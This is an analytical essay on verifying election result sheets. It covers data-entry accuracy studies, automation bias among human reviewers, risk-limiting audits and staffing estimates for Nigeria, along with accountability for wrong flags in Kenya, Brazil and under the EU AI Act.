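The best evidence on double entry comes from outside elections. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to type 30 data sheets once, type them once and then check them by eye, or type them twice. Those who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed twice, and were not significantly better than those who did not check. This is evidence against any plan in which staff glance at a photograph and confirm the number beside it.

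Later, in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 sheets and asked 412 students to find them. Double entry was again the most accurate method, though it was slower than having one person read the sheet aloud. The remaining errors came from students who made their two entries match each other instead of the original, sometimes by adding a new mistake. The researchers suggest giving mismatches to a new person. The Dutch rule that both typists must start again also avoids this problem.

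For typical error rates, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies of medical data published between 1978 and 2008. The last two columns apply their rates to an election with 20 figures per sheet and 176,846 sheets, the number of polling units in Nigeria, on the assumption that errors are independent:

| Method | Errors per 1,000 figures | Sheets with an error | Number of sheets |
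|---|---|---|---|
| Optical scanning | 7.4 | 13.8% | 24,400 |
| One typist | 2.9 | 5.6% | 10,000 |
| Double entry | 1.4 | 2.8% | 4,900 |

Modern software may read handwriting better than the scanners in those studies. Double entry only halves the error rate of a single typist. If two typists each made 2.9 errors per 1,000 figures independently, they would both get the same figure wrong about eight times in a million. The pooled rate for double entry is 1,400 in a million. Some of the difference may come from comparing different studies, few of which were controlled experiments. But some handwriting is hard for everyone, and people resolve mismatches badly.

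In *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012) avoided the first problem by processing the same hospital questionnaires in all three ways. In about 21,600 tick-box fields, single entry produced eight errors, while double entry and the software produced one each. In 297 handwritten number fields, single entry produced two errors, double entry one and the software three, too few to rank the methods. The software also flagged a fifth of the handwritten answers for a person to confirm, so the automated method still relied on people for the hard cases.

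### Why the second reader should not see the first figure

A second reader catches more errors when they cannot see the first reader's figures. Suppose software misreads 1 per cent of the figures on Nigeria's sheets, or about 35,000 of 3.5 million. If reviewers see each figure beside the photograph and catch 82 per cent of the misreadings, as people did with wrong digits in an experiment described below, about 6,400 remain. If a typist instead enters the figures without seeing the software's readings and makes 2.9 errors per 1,000, both will be wrong on only about 100 figures. A third person would then have to settle some 45,000 mismatches. Difficult handwriting would narrow the gap between the two methods, but the typist would lose the advantage only if it misled both typist and software very often.

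Australia adopted blind entry for its Senate ballots at the last minute. Voters number parties or candidates in order of preference, and since 2016 software has read those numbers from scanned ballots. The Australian Electoral Commission at first planned to have people type in only one ballot in 50 without seeing the software's reading. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the system was passing only 59 per cent of its acceptance tests three days before it had to be ready. The commissioner then asked for a person to view every ballot.

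The AEC extended blind entry to all marked ballots. One operator checked only the papers that the software flagged as doubtful. A second operator typed every preference on every paper without seeing what the software or the first operator had recorded, and senior staff settled the mismatches. About 1,800 temporary staff at 540 data entry stations processed 14.4 million papers in a month. The change added between A$6.6 million and A$8.6 million to the cost, or roughly 50 cents per ballot.

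Nobody knows how many errors this prevented, because the AEC did not record how often the software and the typist disagreed or which of them was right. An election authority that pays for a second reading should at least keep both sets of figures, which would give it the software's error rate at no extra cost.

The second reading is not fully independent either. AEC's *2025 federal election Central Senate Scrutiny* (2025) explains that operators verify preferences from the same two-tone scan that the software reads, so a faint pencil stroke that disappears in the scan is missing for both. Operators can also go too fast. An observer in 2016 complained that as operators grew more confident, ballots stayed on the screen for "sometimes only 2 seconds".

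The AEC still uses blind entry for every ballot, and an outside auditor now measures how many errors remain. EY's *AEC Senate Ballot Paper Assurance Detailed Report* (2025) compared a random sample of 11,408 paper ballots with the electronic record and estimated that 0.44 per cent of all ballots had an exception (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.58). The most common exception was a list of preferences cut short in the record.

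That rate slightly overstates the problem. Of the 44 exceptions, four were damaged papers whose preferences the AEC had recorded correctly, and nine made no difference to the count. Without them the rate would be about 0.33 per cent. But three papers in Victoria had no scanned image, so rereading images would not have found them.

### How people treat automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Most experiments on it come from medicine and office work, so they are only a rough guide to how election staff would behave.

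The experiment closest to reading result sheets is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had planted the errors themselves. Participants corrected 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong cell, but caught only 31 per cent of errors that broke a rule they had just learned. Taking a figure from the wrong cell is like entering a vote total in the wrong candidate's row, so people would miss about a quarter of those errors even with the correct figure on the same screen.

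Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. To avoid discouraging rejections, an election authority could make rejecting a figure as easy as accepting it and have someone else type the correct value. A cash bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it.

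Professionals also accept wrong suggestions from automated systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. In a 2026 pilot study, mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they said they trusted them less (*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*).

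Other studies find that people defer much less to automated advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make the changes from right to wrong more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it can't be compared directly with the mammogram figures.

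*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the West Point military academy with the general public. Following wrong advice was fairly rare, at 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice, as an election reviewer would by dismissing a flag on a sheet that somebody had altered.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments on AI explanations, offers a partial explanation. Nine of its studies found automation bias and four did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did work similar to their own jobs, and stronger when online workers judged things they had no stake in. Presiding officers who have just counted the ballots should therefore be less likely to accept a wrong reading than temporary staff at a distant centre, who don't know the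 polling unit and have many other sheets to check.

### Rare errors and endless flags

Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

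This affects flagged sheets as well as unflagged ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 sheets, a reviewer checking the flagged sheets would see 11 sound ones for every altered one, and would soon learn that flagged sheets are nearly always sound. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the altered sheets that were flagged, they would find 63 of the election's 100 altered sheets instead of 90.

Adding reviewers may not catch more errors if a majority vote decides the result. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people labelled images. In one part of the experiment, where 10 per cent of the images contained targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets and a majority vote did worse than a single person. Similarly, if each reviewer misses an altered results sheet 55 per cent of the time, a majority of seven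 independent reviewers will miss it 61 per cent of the time. When errors are rare, it is better to investigate any sheet that even one reviewer doubts.

Another remedy is to add known targets to the queue. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* used this method, though it describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn. For an election, supervisors could mix in copies of sheets with planted errors, kept in a separate system so that the false figures could never reach the count. Even if this did not make reviewers more alert, it would show how many of the altered sheets they missed.

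Garza and colleagues mention a related problem in hospitals, "alert fatigue", where staff see so many warnings that adding more may not be feasible. At Osun's rate of about one flag for every two sheets, reviewers would have good reason to stop treating a flag as a warning. None of these studies tested people who had been checking result sheets for twelve hours, so an election authority would have to compare error rates early and late in a shift to measure the effect of long hours.

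A second AI model used in place of human reviewers can have its own weaknesses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models checking AI-written clinical notes were especially poor at noticing what the notes had left out. In an earlier study of AI-drafted patient messages, doctors caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, but they noticed omissions about as often as other mistakes. In election results, the omission might be a party's row or a whole polling unit.

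### Errors that no flag finds

When people review only flagged sheets, they can correct only the errors that the software flags. If the software flags a share s of the wrong results and reviewers correct a share c of those, they correct s × c of all the errors. With s at 0.9 and c at 0.8, this is 72 per cent, and perfect reviewers would raise it to 90 per cent. In Indonesia, the early flags covered fewer than 3 per cent of the estimated misreadings, so even perfect review would have left more than 97 per cent uncorrected.

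A simulation of errors in American food aid payments, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), illustrates the difference between reviewing only the cases an AI flags and adding ordinary review of the unflagged ones. When the AI detected fewer of the errors, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, while the combined method brought 25. The combined method didn't include a second review of flagged cases, so errors that the first reviewer failed to correct remained.

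Some review must therefore cover sheets that the software passed. In the example of 10,000 sheets, 8,920 have no flag, and ten of those have been altered. A random check of 1,000 unflagged sheets would find only about one of the ten, so it is better for finding out whether there are many missed errors than for correcting them. If reviewers found none in 1,000, they could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among unflagged sheets was below about 0.3 per cent, or about 27 sheets.

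The order of the steps matters more than the size of the sample. Blom, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count*, set out a procedure for ballots that would suit result sheets too:

1. Officials publish the method in advance.
2. They fix the electronic results and give them to the parties' observers.
3. They draw the sample in public, for example by rolling dice to start a published program.
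4. Staff fetch the chosen papers and compare them with the data, without using any of the original software.
5. Observers see the papers and keep their own tally of errors.
6. If the error rate is high or the contest is close, officials enlarge the sample.

If officials drew the sample first, anyone who wanted to cheat would know which results to leave alone.

The AEC's own check in 2016 covered 1,510 papers and found four errors, which suggests an error rate somewhere between 0.07 and 0.7 per cent. Precision depends mainly on the number of papers checked, so the AEC was wrong to call the sample statistically insignificant on the grounds that it was only 0.01 per cent of the ballots. EY's much better sample was only 0.07 per cent. A bigger weakness of the AEC's check was that inspectors looked only at the first six preferences on each paper.

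### Checking the winner with a few thousand ballots

A risk-limiting audit checks only whether the declared winner really won. Officials draw paper ballots at random until they have strong enough evidence that the declared winner won. If they never do, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the declared result. *Election Auditing*, a 2023 guide from the MIT Election Lab, defines the risk limit as the highest probability that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Colorado introduced these audits statewide in 2017.

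Suppose officials declare that X beat Y by 52 per cent to 48, and they choose a risk limit of 10 per cent. In the simplest version, they start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 0.52/0.50, or 1.04, for each sampled ballot for X, and by 0.48/0.50, or 0.96, for each one for Y. They stop when the score reaches 10, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. If X actually tied or lost, the score has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10.

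If X really has 52 per cent, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.52 × ln 1.04 + 0.48 × ln 0.96 = 0.0008

per ballot. It has to reach ln 10, or 2.3, so the audit needs about 2,900 ballots on average. The number hardly depends on whether a hundred thousand people voted or a hundred million.

Officials need to check far fewer ballots if the system records how it read each one, because they can compare each ballot with its record. Changing a vote from Y to X alters the gap by two votes, so a false four-point lead requires errors on at least 2 per cent of ballots. A random sample of 114 ballots would have at most a 10 per cent chance (0.98^114) of including none of these errors. Countries that count by hand have a record for each polling unit but not for each ballot. Auditors there could recount about 114 whole units, chosen with probability proportional to their number of votes.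 At 200 votes per unit, they would recount about 23,000 ballots, and could open one box at a time. If any counts differed, the audit would have to continue.

Close contests require checking many ballots. With the Honduran margin of 27,026 votes, the simple version would need about 54,000 ballots for the two leading candidates, or 69,000 including the others. That is three or four from each polling unit, so officials would have to open nearly every box in the country and might as well do a full recount.

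The audit also relies on the paper record being correct. Rivest (2018), in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended*, acknowledges that people make mistakes in a manual count but defines its result as the correct one, as do most American states. Such an audit would have found swapped candidates or false result sheets if they had changed the winner, but it would not have settled Osun's dispute over the number of accredited voters. According to the MIT guide, there is no consistent evidence that these audits make voters more confident.

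### How many reviewers Nigeria would need

With 176,846 polling units and ten minutes per flag, Nigeria's presidential contest alone would need:

| Share of sheets flagged | Flags | Hours of work | People to finish in one 8-hour shift | People to finish in three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,768 | 295 | 37 | 13 |
| 10% | 17,685 | 2,947 | 369 | 123 |
| 50% | 88,423 | 14,737 | 1,843 | 615 |

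These figures assume one reviewer per flag and no breaks. A second reviewer would double them, and adding Senate and House of Representatives sheets with the same flag rate would triple them. Ten minutes is enough to study an image and perhaps telephone the presiding officer. Recounting the ballots for every flag, at 45 minutes each, would take 4.5 times as long, not including the time to fetch the ballot boxes.

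One well-run office could review the flagged sheets at a flag rate of 1 per cent, but at 50 per cent it would be better to have two people independently type the figures from every sheet. If typing the 20 figures on a sheet takes three minutes, this would take about 17,700 hours of work for the whole country, only 20 per cent more than reviewing the flagged sheets, and it would check the unflagged ones as well. INEC's presiding officers are already supposed to type in their figures. Wherever they did, it would be enough for one more person to type the sheet without seeing the officer's entry. If they all did, the extra typing would take about 8,800 hours.

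### Which flags to check first

With fewer people than that, a commission has to prioritize, and it should start with the flags that could change the result most per minute of work. It should review a sheet where two records differ by 200 votes before one where they differ by two, and a contest whose margin is smaller than the number of disputed votes before one whose margin is larger. If all the flagged sheets in a district could change the gap by at most 3,000 votes and the leader is 20,000 ahead, the commission can review that district later.

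This rule works badly when many small errors point the same way. Suppose 500 flagged sheets each misstate the gap between X and Y by 200 votes, half in each direction, and another 10,000 each favour X by five votes. A team with time for 500 flags would check the large errors first. It would correct 100,000 votes' worth of errors without changing the overall gap, which would still be wrong by 50,000 votes in X's favour. A careful cheat would therefore prefer many small errors.

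Small errors can favor some candidates over others even if nobody cheats. In *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral*, Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020) added random digit errors to real Australian Senate votes. The errors hurt candidates whose supporters listed many preferences, because a longer list has more digits to misread and one mistake can invalidate the ballot. At realistic error rates, they changed the winners only in contests that were already very close. Software that tends to drop the first digit of three-digit totals on result sheets could have a similar effect, because it would mostly take votes from candidates with strong local support.

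The commission should therefore assign a few reviewers only to a random sample of the small flags. They would record the size of each error and which candidate it favoured. In the example, reviewing 200 of the 10,000 small flags would take 33 hours, or one shift for about four people. All 200 errors would favour X by five votes each, and multiplying five by 10,000 would give the missing 50,000 votes.

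## Who answers when a flag is wrong

Even good reviewers will sometimes clear an altered result sheet or hold up a correct one. Asking who is responsible then means asking several things at once:

1. Who may act on the flag, for example by holding back a result, ordering a recount or cancelling a poll?
2. Who must prove that the flag is right or wrong?
3. Who must correct the record in public?
4. Who bears the penalty or the cost?

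Often one group raises a wrong flag and another answers for it. In Bolivia, the OAS called the trend in late votes inexplicable, but the president lost his office and the authorities detained election officials. In the Philippines, Comelec and the groups that received its data each expected the other to remove duplicates in the data.

A reasonable division would be:

| | May act on a flag | Must prove | Must correct in public | Bears the penalty or cost |
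|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official who signs the sheet | Recheck, or recount before signing | What the count was | Mistakes on the sheet, leaving the old figure visible | For false figures and skipped steps, but not for honest arithmetic |
| Election commission | Hold back a result, order a recount | That its own records are sound | Its totals, and any wrong flag it published | Pays for reviews and new polls; its leaders answer for bad rules and poor testing |
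| Software supplier | Nothing | That the software meets agreed error rates | Known faults | Repairs, and damages set in the contract |
| Party, observer or outside body | Complain or publish | Its allegation, with the data and method | Its own claim, as prominently as it made it | For claims it knew were false or refused to check |

### When is it right to cancel a result?

A wrong flag can delay a result, exclude genuine votes or support a false claim of fraud. People notice these harms quickly. A missed error leaves wrong figures in the total, and people may not find it until after the deadline for complaints, if they find it at all.

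The two harms can be compared in unit 014, where X really beat Y by 187 votes to 143. Suppose a check flags the sheet, and the only forgery to fear is one that changes the figures to 137 and 193. Accepting a forged sheet makes the gap between the candidates wrong by 100 votes. Cancelling the result without a new poll makes it wrong by 44, because X loses a genuine lead whether or not the flag was right. If p is the chance that the flag is right, cancelling does less damage than accepting only when

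100p > 44

or when p is above 44 per cent. In the earlier example with 10,000 sheets, only 8.3 per cent of flags were right. At that rate, accepting flagged sheets would produce an average error of about eight votes per sheet, and cancelling them would produce an error of 44.

A recount takes about 45 minutes and avoids both errors. The law should therefore require much stronger evidence for a cancellation than for a recount, and a flag alone should never be enough to cancel.

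### Kenya, 2017

Kenya's courts ruled in 2017 that national officials who doubt a figure may verify it but not alter it. Three activists, Maina Kiai, Khelef Khalifa and Tirop Kitur, had challenged rules that treated presidential results as provisional until the national election commission confirmed them. They won in the High Court in April, and the Court of Appeal of Kenya (2017) agreed in June. Justice William Ouko called the polling unit's form the primary document and described later forms as only tallies of it, according to The Standard's *How court verdicts have shaped recent elections*.

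The legal scholar Ochieng argues in *Protecting the Integrity of the Electoral Process* that the ruling makes elections look fairer because it removes the old suspicion that officials tamper with results at the national centre. The ruling should still allow staff there to correct a misreading by software, since the figure on their server is only a copy. But if the presiding officer in unit 014 had swapped the candidates' votes, national officials could not have corrected this even if every party agent agreed, and X would have had to go to court.

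That is a drawback, though probably one worth accepting where people distrust the national office. An official with the power to change 143 to 187 for a good reason can also misuse it, and the agents who watched the count will not be there to object. The Dutch procedure avoids this problem by sending doubtful results back to the municipality.

Kenyans voted for president on 8 August 2017, and the commission declared Uhuru Kenyatta the winner three days later. The runner-up, Raila Odinga, petitioned the Supreme Court of Kenya on 18 August. On 1 September the court annulled the election and ordered a new one within 60 days. According to the Carter Center (2017), an American observer group, the main reason was that the election failed to meet the constitution's requirement that elections be simple, secure, transparent and verifiable.

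The dispute was largely about missing records. On 14 August the commission's chief executive, Ezra Chiloba, admitted that it could not yet supply Odinga with all the polling units' result sheets, according to Nation's *Key points in Supreme Court presidential petition judgement*. The court then ordered the commission to open its servers. The commission failed to give access to its logs, which could have shown whether anyone had broken in, or to the servers holding the forms that polling units and constituencies had sent.

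HBriefs' *Raila Amolo Odinga & Ors v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* reports that, because the commission had custody of the records, "the burden of proof shifted to it", and that it failed to show it had transmitted the results lawfully. In Osun, by contrast, the burden stayed with the petitioners although the commission there held the devices.

Kenya's approach is better. Whoever holds a record should have to produce it, and the challenger should then have to prove what is wrong with it. Otherwise, a commission could win a case by refusing to hand over the evidence against it.

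The judges went too far when they said the commission's refusal to hand over its logs left them no option but to accept Odinga's claim that either intruders had doctored the data or the commission's own officials had interfered with it. A commission might also withhold its logs because they were incomplete or would reveal weak security. The refusal was a good reason to treat the result as unverified, which was enough to annul it, but it did not show that anybody had changed a vote.

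In *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017*, the Supreme Court of Kenya also upheld the finality of the count at the polling unit. It adopted the Court of Appeal's view that nobody should expose that count to any risk of "variation or subversion". So officials could not change the polling units' figures, but they had to show how they got from those figures to the national total.

Commission staff had disobeyed the court, but voters had to vote again and taxpayers had to pay for the new election. Penalizing the staff responsible would have been fairer, but it could not have replaced the missing evidence.

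### Brazil, 2022

Brazilians vote on electronic machines. After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defeated President Jair Bolsonaro in the second round of the 2022 election, Bolsonaro's coalition asked the electoral court to invalidate the votes from five older models, which made up nearly 60 per cent of all the machines. It claimed that these machines' activity logs all showed the same identification number, so nobody could trace a result to a particular machine. According to Congresso em Foco, Bolsonaro would have won if only the votes from the remaining machines had counted.

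The court's technical staff answered that every machine had other identifiers. Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Petição Cível nº 0601958-94.2022.6.00.0000* (2022) explains how they work:

1. Each machine has a unique number in its hardware.
2. When officials prepare the machine, software combines this number with the polling unit, the date and time, the data set and a random number to produce a "load code".
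3. The machine writes the load code in its log and on its result sheet.
4. It also signs its results with its own digital key, and the court published these signatures online.

The staff argued that the load code made the results traceable regardless of the number in the old logs, which suggests that the anomaly was real. But an error in one field of a log is a reason to check the other fields, which identified the machine here, and the error was not evidence that the machine had miscounted.

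The coalition also argued that the candidates' vote shares differed suspiciously between the newest machines and the older ones. The staff replied that regional offices had mostly concentrated the newest machines in particular municipalities, so the comparison was between places with different political preferences. The OAS's critics had made a similar point about late votes in Bolivia. A few municipalities in Brazil did use both kinds of machine, and comparing results within them would have been a fairer test.

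Alexandre de Moraes, the court's president, gave the coalition 24 hours to extend its request to the first round, which had used the same machines. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party had gained seats in Congress in that round. The coalition asked the court to investigate only the second round and, if it found faults, to apply the consequences to both rounds. Moraes dismissed the request on 23 November, the day after it arrived, and fined the coalition for litigating in bad faith.

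He based the fine on the price of the machines:

279,383 machines × R$4,114.70 × 2% = R$22,991,544.60

The penalty comes to about R$82 per machine, so a party that made an equally baseless claim about a single machine would have paid only that much. The formula seems arbitrary, because the harm from a false fraud claim has little to do with what voting machines cost.

Moraes also blocked the coalition parties' public funding until they paid the fine. Two of them, PP and Republicanos, told him that nobody had consulted them and they did not dispute the result. He excused them, and the Liberal Party had to pay alone. The full court unanimously upheld the fine on 15 December (Melo, 2022, *Brazil electoral court upholds BRL 22.9 mi fine on Liberal Party*).

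The court was right to reject the request. A party that believed the machines were unreliable should have doubted its own first-round gains too, so its reluctance to include them is fair evidence of bad faith. But the court runs Brazil's elections and owns the machines. Its staff supplied the technical defence, and its president judged the complaint and set the fine, all within about a day. An independent expert's report would have convinced more people, even if it had reached the same conclusion.

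Moraes also referred for investigation the Liberal Party's leader and Carlos Rocha, whose studies the party had used for its claim. In October 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced Rocha to seven and a half years in prison in the case over the attempted coup. It convicted him on two of five charges, according to Correio Braziliense (2025), although one justice thought there was no evidence to convict the defendants. Rocha was appealing that December, when the federal police reported that they could not find him to place him under house arrest (Rondônia Dinâmica, *PF considera que presidente do Instituto Voto Legal está foragido*, 2025). The case was about much more than a mistaken analysis, so it should not be read as a precedent for prosecuting people who publish a wrong flag.

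Honest critics need protection from penalties meant for dishonest ones. The reporters who added up the Obio/Akpor sheets said how many polling units they had missed, so readers could check whether the gap mattered. A person who publishes a flag with its data and limits, and corrects it if it proves wrong, should not be fined. Courts should penalize only people who knew a claim was false or refused to make an obvious check. By that standard, the OAS should have corrected its graphs publicly, but its sorting error would not have justified punishing anyone.

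### What European rules require

On 9 February 2022, the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights and democracy, adopted guidelines on technology in elections. The guidelines propose requirements and safeguards for national law and practice, according to the Council's *Information and communication technologies in elections*.

The guidelines cover software used by electoral authorities or on their behalf, so an authority cannot avoid them by hiring a contractor. They exclude electronic voting and electronic counting of ballots, which a separate Council of Europe recommendation from 2017 covers. Software that reads result sheets should therefore come under the 2022 guidelines, while machines that count ballots, like those in the Philippines, would come under the recommendation. Neither would apply to a newspaper that built its own tally. The guidelines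 carry no penalties, so their effect depends on whether countries write them into law.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Under Article 14, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the body using the system must give these people the necessary training and authority. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.

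### Is checking software high-risk?

Point 8(b) of the Act's Annex III covers AI intended for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or for influencing how people vote. It leaves out systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign.

Software that checks results should arguably be included. In Honduras, an automatic check held back tally sheets containing far more votes than the winning margin, and it could have decided the presidency if nobody had cleared them. Officials also see the flags directly. If an authority publishes flags between two rounds of voting or before a new poll, they could affect turnout.

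The case against classifying a checking program as high-risk is stronger. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by European Partnership for Democracy, explains that draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, require a system to be specifically intended to affect voters' choices or turnout. A checking program is meant to find errors in votes already cast. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists software used only to scan and tally ballots among its examples of systems that are not high-risk.

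That example does not quite settle the matter, because a program that flags suspicious sheets does more than read and add. But to be high-risk, the program would still have to match one of the purposes in Annex III, and that list is exhaustive. Even the European Partnership for Democracy, which thinks the Act protects elections too weakly, would leave software that verifies voter lists out of the high-risk category, although its errors could stop people from voting.

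Software that checks results is therefore probably not high-risk under the Act. Software that only does simple sums may not count as AI at all, since the Act's preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Oddly, the Act would require human oversight of an AI chatbot that recommends a party, but probably not of an AI system that could hold back thousands of result sheets.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats human oversight as a duty that follows from being high-risk, and says that a supplier cannot avoid that classification just by requiring a person to be involved. If checking software did fall under point 8(b), its supplier could still seek an exemption by showing that the software performed only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. That would be plausible for a program that sorts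 sheets for review, but much less so for one that blocks uploads.

The same program might be high-risk in a courtroom, because point 8(a) covers AI intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law. A tool designed to identify forged sheets for judges would probably be high-risk but, according to the Commission's examples, one that only organised the evidence in an election petition would not be.

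These guidelines are drafts, and the European Partnership for Democracy expects a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also moved the start date for the duties on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use before then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Even if a court classed checking software as high-risk, an election authority could therefore use an existing system for several more years without meeting the oversight rules.

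### Can anyone make the supplier pay?

A losing candidate would find it hard to sue the company whose software raised a wrong flag. The candidate has no contract with the company and would have to prove that the flag, rather than an official's decision, caused their defeat. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost private data, not for a wrong vote total.

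The election commission's contract is of little use unless it specifies how many errors are acceptable. Suppose it lets the software wrongly flag 1 per cent of correct sheets. Before the election, an independent tester could run the software on 1,000 handwritten sheets known to be correct. Software that just met the limit would wrongly flag about ten, and the chance of it flagging 16 or more would be under 5 per cent. The contract could therefore treat 16 or more wrong flags as a failure. Software that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of correct sheets would flag about 30 and almost certainly fail. The contract would also need a separate test, using sheets with planted errors, to measure how many errors the software misses.

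The supplier should answer for software that does not do what the contract says, and the commission should answer for the rule it asked for. Suppose Nigeria's commission told a supplier to compare each sheet with the count from only one accreditation device. The commission would then be at fault for wrong flags in polling units with two devices. If the supplier had instead agreed to add the counts from both devices and forgot, the supplier would be at fault.

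A commission that ignores a failed test also takes on much of the responsibility. In Honduras, the supplier may have delivered a poor product, but the council went ahead with it after the bad rehearsal.

Contracts should also give the commission ownership of the logs and the right to disclose them. If a supplier can refuse to show a court its rules and logs, a challenger is in the same position as Odinga, except that the commission may not have access either.

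### The reviewer who takes the blame

Putting a person's name on every decision can be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. A temporary worker who clears hundreds of flags a night, with no access to the paper records and no say over the software, could easily be in this position.

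Malawi provides some evidence for the objection. Presiding officers had to admit in sworn statements that they had altered their sheets, but other people had designed the forms and the software and told the officers to make the figures balance.

Ordinary human error is another reason to be cautious about punishing reviewers. A reviewer as accurate as the people who checked figures from company reports would miss about nine of 50 misread figures. Punishing reviewers for each miss would encourage them to reject everything.

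Without named reviewers, everyone can too easily blame the system or each other, as happened over the Philippine duplicates. If nobody has to sign a decision, the public cannot tell whether a person examined a flag or a program cleared it.

Reviewers should be named but held responsible only for what they controlled. They should answer for whether they examined the evidence, followed the instructions and recorded an honest reason. The commission's leaders should answer for the workload, the training and the decision to use the software. If the log shows that one person cleared 400 sheets in an hour, or one every nine seconds, the manager who set that pace should bear more of the responsibility than the reviewer.

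Indonesia's ethics council was right to warn the election commission's members rather than the poll workers, because the members had designed the procedure and the poll workers could not correct the software's readings.

The same principle should apply in Nigeria in January. If a device blocks the upload of a correct sheet and the presiding officer cannot override it, the officer should not face a penalty for failing to transmit the result. An officer who does override the device should have to explain why.

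Reviewers in a close election may receive threats, so the published record could show a code instead of each reviewer's name, while a court keeps the list of names.

### What to record

To work out later who was at fault, investigators need a record of each flag that contains:

- the rule that produced it, including any threshold, and the software version
- the image that the reviewer saw, with its hash
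- the software's reading and every later change to the figures
- the reviewer's decision, the reason for it and the reviewer's code
- the time of each step, including when each device finished uploading

Suppose the official total contains 137 votes for X in unit 014 instead of 187. These records would point to different people depending on what had happened:

| What the records show | Who should answer |
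|---|---|
| The image clearly shows 187, and the reviewer approved 137 | The reviewer, unless tests show that most reviewers would have done the same |
| The image is illegible, and the reviewer had no access to the paper | The commission |
| An untested software update began reading 8 as 3 | The supplier if it installed the update without permission, otherwise the commission |
| The reviewer entered 187, but the total still used 137 | The commission, or the supplier if the software failed to save the change |
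| The image shows 137, but the agents' copies show 187 | Whoever altered the sheet between the two times |

A reason is necessary because "cleared" alone could mean either a misread digit or a sheet that the reviewer never opened. The times matter because a flag can be reasonable when the software raises it but wrong an hour later, once a slow upload like those in Osun has finished.

Election authorities should also keep the records until the last appeal is over. The AI Act requires bodies that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. In Osun, the tribunal ruled more than six months after the vote, and the Supreme Court ruled almost ten months after it.

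The records are small enough that storage space is no reason to delete them. At two kilobytes each, excluding images, records for all 176,846 of Nigeria's polling units would total about 350 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The commission should not have the only copy of the records, because it could refuse to release them, as Kenya's did, or change them. The commission could give a copy to a court every night and publish the file's hash, which would expose any later change to a reviewer's decision.
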